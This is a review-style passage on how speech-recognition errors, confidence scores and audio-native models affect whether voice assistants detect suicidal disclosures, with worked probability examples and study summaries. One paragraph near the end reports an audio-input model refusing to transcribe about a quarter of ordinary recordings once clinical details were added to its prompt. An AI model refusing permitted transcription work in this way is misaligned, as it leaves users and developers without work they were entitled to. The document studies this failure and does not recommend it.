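### Does repeating a disclosure help?

People who mention suicide several times give ASR several chances to get it right. Suppose it misses each mention with a probability of 0.17, about the rate at which Google's older service missed patients' words about death and self-harm in therapy. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing three mentions is

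0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%.

But all three mentions come from the same voice, on the same phone, in the same room. If whispering is the only cause of the misses, and the system loses everything a whispering speaker says, it will either catch all three mentions or miss all three, so the probability of missing them all stays at 17%.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose one conversation in five is whispered, and ASR misses 65% of mentions in those conversations and 5% in the others. The average is still 17%, but the probability of missing all three mentions is

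0.2 × 0.65³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.055, or 5.5%.

That is eleven times the figure for independent misses. Nearly all of the risk falls on people who whisper, for whom the probability is 27%. These numbers are invented, but losses in whispered speech do cluster in particular speakers and messages, so the figure that assumes independence is almost certainly too low.

### Suicide-risk classifiers

*A Study on AI-Based Suicide Risk Detection from Counseling Conversations* comes closest to a direct test. Lee and Yoon ran two speech recognisers on 5,313 sessions from a Korean collection of welfare call-centre recordings, then used GPT-4o-mini to classify each session as involving suicide risk or not.

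| | Whisper tiny | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 68% | 100% |
| Risk sessions missed, of 937 | about 40 | 72 |
| False alarms, of 4,376 other sessions | about 40 | 252 |

WER overstates the damage to a transcript, which helps explain how the model could catch more than 90% of the risk sessions with a WER of 100%. In one of the paper's examples, Whisper wrote the Korean for "now" in full where the speaker had used a contraction. The change kept the meaning but gave the three-word sentence a WER of 33%.

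The sessions also averaged 106 sentences, so the classifier had many chances to find a sign of risk. Many of the other callers were probably asking about something different, such as benefits or hospitals, which would make the two groups easier to tell apart. Lee and Yoon's study is therefore weak evidence about a single whispered sentence. They also give no result for accurate transcripts, so their study can't show how many cases the classifier missed because of errors by even the better recogniser.

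The extra false alarms are harder to explain. The garbled text might have contained alarming words by chance, or GPT-4o-mini might have treated incoherence as a sign of distress.

*Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also compared two recognisers, using recordings of Chinese adolescents, half of them at risk of suicide. On answers to a question about extreme distress, a classifier was 57% accurate with either recogniser. On descriptions of a picture of a face, it was 56% accurate with one and 53% with the other. Guessing would be right half the time, so the classifier had very little accuracy to lose to transcription errors.

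Most other studies can't separate ASR errors from the model's own mistakes. Rao and colleagues write that language models are robust to ASR noise, but they didn't test this on their hotline calls. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by using human transcripts, out of concern that ASR errors could mislead the model.

### Depression scores and emotions

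Better-controlled comparisons exist for milder transcript damage. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 111 people in Scotland describing their lives during the COVID-19 lockdown. Three small language models estimated each person's anxiety and depression on scales from 0 to 21, first from a human transcript and then from three Whisper transcripts with WERs of 8.6 to 10.1%.

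Switching from human to ASR transcripts changed the scores from two of the models, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, by an average of one point or less. Llama-3.1-8B's scores changed by up to two points on average and became less consistent between runs. When the researchers ran it three times on the same human transcripts, agreement between runs was 0.75 for anxiety and 0.82 for depression, where 1 is perfect. With the least accurate ASR transcripts, agreement fell to 0.36 and 0.38. A developer can't assume that one model will tolerate ASR errors because another does.

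Phi-4's anxiety scores matched speakers' own questionnaire answers slightly better with the least accurate transcripts than with human-made ones. Loweimi and colleagues attribute this to Whisper leaving out "erm", which Phi-4 had been treating as a sign of anxiety. Their speakers had a median age of 62 and weren't in crisis. An overall score also draws on everything a person says, so one wrong word rarely matters much.

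The same problem affects larger studies. *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) estimated depression severity from Whisper transcripts of clinical trial interviews, and its total scores had a correlation of 0.867 with expert ratings. But suicidal thoughts are only one of the ten symptoms in the total, so the estimate for that symptom could be badly wrong without changing the total much.

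Emotion recognition from text gets less accurate as WER rises. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Transcripts* (Li, Bell and Lai, 2024) describes a model trained to sort acted dialogues into four emotions from the words alone. The model was 63.2% accurate with human transcripts, 63.0% at a WER of 12% and 52.8% at a WER of 40%. When it also received the sound, accuracy fell by at most about four points. These results probably understate the harm ASR errors would do to a disclosure that depends on one phrase, because emotion usually shows in many words of a sentence.

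ASR can also add emotional words that nobody said. Culnan, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Me, myself, and ire*, counted emotional words in transcripts of the television series *Friends*. All three recognisers produced fewer than the speakers had said, but some lines gained emotional words. These were old systems with WERs above 80%, but the finding fits the false alarms in the Korean study.

### Filters and thresholds

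Some assistants run a separate safety filter on the transcript, and the filter's design affects how much transcription errors reduce its accuracy. *SeaAlert* (2026) tested two classifiers on maritime distress messages after adding simulated radio noise and transcribing them with ASR. One classifier ignored word order, while the other, RoBERTa, used the context around each word. On safety messages, one of the categories tested, the first classifier's score fell by 0.60 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while RoBERTa's fell by 0.09. A crisis filter that looks for particular words could be similarly vulnerable to transcription errors.

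Testing a filter on typed messages may not reveal how it handles damaged transcripts. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that removing capitals and punctuation, which some recognisers leave out, made almost no difference to how well language models identified users' requests. Misspellings reduced accuracy, and the model that was most accurate on clean text lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as a newer version from the same developer.

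Noise can also make a filter's confidence threshold unreliable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that, for every system tested, thresholds chosen on clean text met a 95% target on clean text but missed it on text with typing errors. ASR errors are usually real words, not misspellings, so they could be harder for a filter to detect.

### How many errors reach a medical note?

Doctors increasingly use software that transcribes a consultation and then uses a language model to write the notes. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested five such products on recordings of 14 simulated visits. Four of the products provided transcripts, which had an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note, but only 19.5% of those errors reached the note.

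Anderson and colleagues suggest that the language model may partly compensate for ASR errors. It may well do so, but an error also disappears if the model leaves that part of the conversation out of the note. The notes omitted or, less often, misreported about a quarter of the key facts. The 19.5% figure therefore isn't the chance that a damaged disclosure would mislead an assistant, which has to answer the message it has just received. The recordings were also made for training scribes, not to represent people in distress.

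### When a language model corrects the transcript

A developer can ask a language model to correct the transcript before the assistant answers. Li and colleagues combined this kind of correction with information from the audio, which lowered WER and gave better emotion recognition than using the best uncorrected transcript.

Correction works best when an error produces an odd phrase and the context points to one repair. A model could confidently change "end in my life" to "ending my life". Correction is riskier when a harmless repair is also possible. If someone says "I want to end it tonight" and ASR writes "I want to end in tonight", a corrector might change this to "I want to eat in tonight". The answering model could have worked out the original from the garbled version, but it now receives a fluent sentence about eating at home.

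The corrector tends to keep the ordinary reading because that reading is usually right. Suppose people say "I want to edit tonight" 500 times as often as "I want to end it tonight", and ASR transcribes one in ten of these disclosures as "edit". When the transcript reads "I want to edit tonight", the odds are then 500 to 0.1, or 5,000 to 1, that the person meant editing. If they had just said "I can't cope any more", and that remark is 100 times as common before the disclosure as before talk of editing, the odds fall to 50 to 1. A corrector that chooses the likeliest wording will still leave "edit" in place. It will be right in about 98% of such cases, but a 2% chance that someone is planning to end their life tonight is far too high to ignore.

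A model can also make a statement more serious. Kim and colleagues give an example in which a language model summarised a teenager's answer, garbled by ASR, for signs of suicide risk. The transcript mentioned being "unhappy", crying and going to sleep. The summary was much clearer, but it began "I would sleep to cope with extreme emotional distress". "Extreme emotional distress" came from the interviewer's question, which the researchers had included in the prompt. The summary also left out a confusing line about feeling happy "through the screen".

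In the medical study, one product made an error in the other direction. A doctor planned to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis to hospital immediately and start antibiotics, but the product's note said that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection. The note read like a reasonable plan. The product didn't provide a full transcript, so the error could have come from either ASR or the language model.

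Developers can limit the harm by giving the answering model the original ASR transcript alongside the corrected one. That would preserve the clue in "end in tonight". It wouldn't help with "edit tonight", because the recogniser had already produced a fluent sentence.

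## Can a voice assistant find out that it misheard?

A cascaded assistant can sometimes detect a doubtful transcript, because many recognisers score each word for how likely it is to be right. On ordinary recordings, these scores miss about half of the errors, and words that the recogniser left out have no score. Software that detects distress in the voice could flag some of the disclosures that the scores miss, but nearly all of its alarms would be false if it ran on everyday conversations.

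### What ASR could pass on

Besides the transcript, ASR could give the language model a confidence score for each word, a list of alternative transcripts, and a warning when it detects speech but transcribes few or no words. A simple cascade passes on only the transcript.

A confidence score usually runs from 0 to 1. The simplest is the probability that the decoder gave to the word it wrote. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, describe another, which uses the probabilities of all V words or word pieces that the decoder could have written:

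confidence = 1 + (1 / ln V) × Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each candidate. The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if every candidate is equally likely. A high score can hide real doubt. If V is 1,000 and the decoder splits its probability equally between "do" and "don't", the score is 0.90, although the choice is a coin toss.

A list of alternative transcripts can show which words are in doubt. A decoder that compares whole sentences could rank "I want to edit tonight" first and "I want to end it tonight" a close second, and the language model could then ask the speaker which they meant. Hernandez and colleagues cite several systems that use such lists to correct transcripts. But many harmless sentences sound like alarming ones, so a model that treated every alternative as a possible disclosure would raise many false alarms. The list also can't contain words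 whose sound never reached the decoder.

The warning about untranscribed speech would help most with whispers. For example, someone might whisper for four seconds and get the transcript "I'm going to bed", which takes about one second to say. An app could compare the two durations and pass the language model a warning that something is probably missing. This works only if the voice activity detector (VAD) recognises whispering as speech.

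### How well does confidence predict errors?

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings, each three minutes long. They flagged every word whose confidence score fell below a threshold. Depending on the recogniser, 41 to 55% of flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 36 to 64% of the errors. These figures overstate how well the flags would work in use, because the researchers picked the best threshold for each recording after seeing where the errors were.

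Those recordings were of ordinary speech. On the acted laboratory dialogues described earlier, Li and colleagues found that one recogniser gave correct words an average score of 0.97 and wrong words 0.87, while another gave averages of 0.95 and 0.70. A threshold that suits one system could be useless for another. Scores tended to be lower where errors were more common. For sad speech, the first recogniser averaged 0.92 on utterances of up to ten words and 0.97 on those of thirty or more.

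A recogniser's confidence score can stay fairly high when speech is slurred. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (2026) reports average confidence scores from wav2vec 2.0 models for 3,229 speakers of 12 languages: 0.920 for people without a speech disorder, 0.918 for mild disorders, 0.890 for moderate ones and 0.811 for severe ones. The scores depended mainly on how slow or broken up the speech was, and much less on whether the consonants were distinct. If that holds for other recognisers, a low-confidence warning could go off needlessly when someone speaks slowly but clearly, and might not go off when someone speaking at normal speed blurs the end of "don't".

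Tests with noise suggest that confidence scores are least reliable when conditions are worst. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added speech-like noise to recordings and transcribed them with Whisper. Errors began to climb once the noise was louder than the voice, but Whisper's confidence scores remained a fairly good guide until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels louder. When it was more than 5 decibels louder, 11.1% of the word pieces Whisper wrote were wrong but still had a score of at least 0.7. Adding a small model that lowered suspicious scores reduced this to 6.6%. Noise only approximates the effect of sobbing, which changes the voice itself.

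Developers could also try to detect errors by comparing the output of several recognisers. Moure and colleagues wanted to give a fine-tuned model clinical notes about a speaker only when the recording was hard to transcribe. When they used the true error rates to choose those recordings, the word error rate fell from 6.65% to 5.99%. They then tried to identify the hard recordings without the correct transcripts, using disagreement between systems, clinicians' severity ratings and features of the audio, but none of these reproduced the gain.

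Confidence scores are more clearly useful for keeping a language model from changing words that were recognised correctly. Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B to correct transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease, then tested it on 633 TORGO sentences from speakers with mild to moderate dysarthria. The uncorrected transcripts had a WER of 10.8%. Correction without confidence scores raised it to 20.0%, partly by replacing correct but unusual words, such as "teased" with "asked". A version trained with the scores had a WER of 10.6%, so it avoided nearly all the added errors but fixed very few of the original ones. A wrong word can still get a high score. In another example from the paper, the recogniser wrote "trained" for "trading" with a score of 0.96, higher than the scores of two correct words in the same sentence.

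### Why a missing word has no score

A confidence score is attached to a word in the transcript. *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) explains that missing words therefore can't be scored, unlike wrong or extra words. Kuhn and colleagues had to exclude 7,489 missing words from their analysis, a little under a fifth of all the errors. The problem is far more serious for whispers, because nearly all the errors that whispering adds are missing words.

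Dropping a doubtful word can even raise the score of the sentence. One common sentence score is the geometric mean of the word scores. Suppose someone says "I don't want to be here any more" through tears, and the decoder gives "don't" a score of 0.40 and the other seven words 0.98 each. The sentence scores

(0.98⁷ × 0.40)^(1/8) ≈ 0.88.

If speech recognition leaves out "don't" and the other words' scores stay the same, the sentence scores 0.98. In practice, "want", the word that took its place, might get a lower score that reflects some of the uncertainty. If a voice activity detector has removed the sound of "don't", the score for "want" won't reflect the missing word.

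*Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence with Deletion Prediction* (2021) warns that an utterance can have both high confidence and a high word error rate when the recognizer leaves words out. Its model learns to estimate how much is missing as well as whether each transcribed word is right, and learning both together also made the confidence scores more accurate. This looks like the more promising approach for disclosures, although the model would need whispered and tearful speech in its training data.

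*RED-ACE* (2022) describes an error detector that uses confidence scores and deliberately excludes words dropped from otherwise correct sentences. The paper argues that such cases are rare, at 0.37% of words in clean recordings, and that an editing tool would have nothing to highlight. This is reasonable for an editing tool but a poor argument for a crisis filter, because dropping a word like "don't" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

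### Asking the speaker

The speaker knows what they said, so the obvious remedy is to ask them, but it is hard to decide when. On the German transcripts that Kuhn and colleagues used for a user study, a balanced threshold flagged about 4% of the words. At the recordings' average pace of about 155 words a minute, an assistant that asked about every flagged word would interrupt about six times a minute, often about words it had heard correctly.

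Showing people the doubtful words doesn't necessarily help either. In that study, 36 people corrected transcripts while listening to the recordings. They removed 47% of the errors with no highlighting, 48% with highlighting at the balanced threshold and 45% at a more sensitive one. They were correcting someone else's speech and couldn't replay it, so a speaker checking their own words on a screen might do better. However, someone who is crying or has the phone to their ear may not look at the screen.

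An assistant could ask for clarification only when the possible transcripts call for different replies. Confusing "I'll call Jan" with "I'll call Jen" does little harm. But if one transcript could be a disclosure, as when "edit" might be "end it", the assistant should ask even when that transcript is much less likely.

How the assistant asks matters too, because being asked to repeat a disclosure may be very hard on the person, who may have needed several attempts to say it once. "Sorry, I didn't catch that" could sound like a refusal to hear them, and it's easy to answer "never mind". Someone who whispered because a parent is in the next room can't safely repeat it more loudly. Pressure can also make speech harder to recognise, as one person who stutters told Apple's researchers when describing being cut off.

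A clarifying question is easier to answer if it includes the assistant's best guess. If the assistant said "I may have missed part of that. Did you say you don't want to be here any more?", the person would only need to say yes. ASR tends to lose very short replies, so buttons on the screen would be a useful second way to respond, and a silent one. A spoken question about suicide could also reveal the disclosure to anyone within earshot, so an app could show the question on the screen instead when it detects whispering.

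When ASR produces no usable guess, the assistant can still say that it heard something and is listening. This is better than answering a fragment as if it were the whole message. These suggestions are based on reasoning about the situation and would need testing with people who have used a crisis service.

### Detecting distress in the voice

A separate detector could analyse the sound and warn the language model that the speaker seems distressed, whatever the transcript contains. *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, an Australian study from 2022, reports that its model correctly sorted 99.85% of 470,032 slices of speech, each 40 milliseconds long, into low or imminent risk of suicide.

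Neighbouring slices overlapped by half. According to the paper, the researchers held out one caller at a time, trained the model on the other callers, and tested it on all of the held-out caller's slices. If slices from one caller had been in both the training and the test data, the model could have scored well just by matching voices.

There are still good reasons to doubt the figure. The slices came from only 281 callers, and all 700 errors came from one of them, so the result amounts to 280 of 281 callers sorted correctly. The researchers seem to have used every caller's data to choose which voice features to include, and they set the cut-off between low and imminent risk using the results for all the held-out callers. They also removed 236 moderate-risk calls, which are probably the hardest to classify. Fifteen of the 77 imminent-risk calls, and none of the low-risk ones, came from an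 emergency number, so differences between the services' recordings may have helped separate the two groups. An earlier regression on nearly the same features explained only 12% of the variation in risk, which is hard to reconcile with almost perfect classification.

The percentage understates how much the model's one error matters. The caller was intoxicated and may have been attempting suicide, but spoke calmly and answered every question. The researchers suggest that analysing the words might catch such callers, but this would again require an accurate transcript.

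*Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* gives a more believable estimate. It used 273 clips from 164 calls to a hotline in northwest China, and no call had clips in both the training and test data. The best of four models was 75% accurate and identified 76% of the high-risk clips. With simpler voice features, the best model was 49% accurate, no better than chance. These figures are imprecise because the test set held only about 33 calls.

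Every clip in the Chinese study featured someone talking about suicide. The model had to judge how serious the risk was, which is a different task from noticing one person in crisis among people asking about recipes and train times. The researchers also excluded calls in which the caller's expression was too unclear to assess, and ASR might also fail on some of those callers.

### How many alarms would be real?

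Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of crises and correctly stays silent in 95% of other conversations. These are assumed numbers, and they are better than the Chinese study's results. In 100,000 conversations, the outcome would be:

| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 |
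| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 2%, would be real, which is too few to justify sending police to somebody's home after each one. If an alarm only prompted the language model to ask how the person was feeling, one needless question in every twenty ordinary conversations might be acceptable, though users who were asked often might learn to dismiss the question.

Requiring a second sign of trouble would make the alarms more reliable. Suppose that ASR confidence is low in half of the crisis conversations and 5% of the others, and that the assistant acts only when confidence is low and the voice sounds distressed. If the two signs are unrelated within each group, it would act in 45 crises and about 250 other conversations, so 15% of the alarms would be real. But it would miss 55 crises instead of 10. The signs may also be related, since a person shouting over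 a noisy party could produce both.

### TRIDENT's combination of words and voice

*TRIDENT*, a design published in December 2025 for emergency calls in the Caribbean, combines these signals to decide which callers a human dispatcher should hear first. It is meant for disasters such as hurricanes, when every line is busy. A waiting caller would describe the emergency for 15 to 30 seconds, and a small computer would take up to a minute to process the recording.

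The system checks whether the transcript's average confidence is at least 0.7, whether a language model rates the content as urgent, and whether the voice sounds distressed. A caller with a poor transcript and a distressed voice goes to the front of the queue. Stress can broaden a caller's dialect and make it harder to transcribe, so the designers treat a poor transcript as a possible sign of an emergency. Urgent words also move a caller up the queue, which protects people who report something terrible in a calm voice.

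Quiet callers fare worse, because a call goes to the lowest-priority queue as a possible technical fault if confidence, urgency and vocal distress are all low. The distress score gives a weight of 30% to raised pitch, 35% to pitch variation, 15% to irregular vocal-fold vibration and 20% to loudness. A whisper has no pitch or vibration to measure, so it should score at most 0.20, well below the 0.5 threshold for distress. A despairing caller who speaks quietly in a flat voice would probably score low too. In the Australian hotline study, callers at imminent risk tended to speak more softly than callers at low risk.

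The designers haven't tested the whole system on emergency calls. They based their expectations on tests of separate components and on other people's research, and they haven't compared the queue order with dispatchers' own judgement. The thresholds are also provisional. *TRIDENT* wasn't built for suicidal disclosures, but a developer who borrowed the idea could fix its most obvious weakness by treating quiet speech with few transcribed words as a reason to check on the person. A consumer assistant would still lack dispatchers who can listen to the recording themselves.

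### Do audio-native models avoid the problem?

An audio-native model can in principle use both the tone of voice and the sound of an unclear word. Ayllon and colleagues tested whether tone of voice helps in practice. They gave 15 voice systems the same words either as audio or as a transcript, and people rated how well each system responded to the speaker's emotion. Five of the systems were modular, and most of those were cascades.

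On nine naturalistic scenarios, four systems did better with audio, ten did worse and one did equally well. On ten scripted scenarios, ten did better with audio and five did worse. Nine systems did better with audio on one set and worse on the other, so much of the difference may be due to chance or the particular recordings. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale with audio on both sets, while audio made almost no difference to the scores of three Gemini models. In a related test of replies to emotionally ambiguous speech, a modular system built around the older GPT-4o came first, narrowly ahead of GPT-Realtime-2.

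These results concern tone, but the same benchmark also tested whether systems could recover important information from a bad telephone line. The published scores combine that task with tasks on calming urgent callers and satisfying hostile ones. Three audio-native models led the combined ranking, but they may have understood the distorted words better or only handled urgent and hostile callers better.

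The dysarthric recordings that Moure and colleagues used give more direct evidence on unclear words. The best open models that combine a language model with audio input, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral-Small, had WERs of 13.8% and 13.9%, compared with 13.4% for the best dedicated recogniser and 14.4% for Whisper large-v3. Direct audio input gave the general models no clear advantage. However, the task was transcription, and a model that misspells a word might still respond to its meaning.

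A language model that takes audio input can also mistake the spoken words for a request to itself and refuse to transcribe them, a failure that a transcript-only recogniser doesn't have. When Moure and colleagues added clinical details to the prompt, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings, up from 2.4%. A developer who adds a note such as "the speaker sounds distressed" should check for side effects like this one.

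Audio-native models can also mishear speech as something fluent but wrong, as GPT-4o did with the slurred sentence about misguided souls. A cascade that shows its transcript gives the person a chance to spot such an error. If an audio-native assistant only speaks its reply, the person has to infer the error from the reply.
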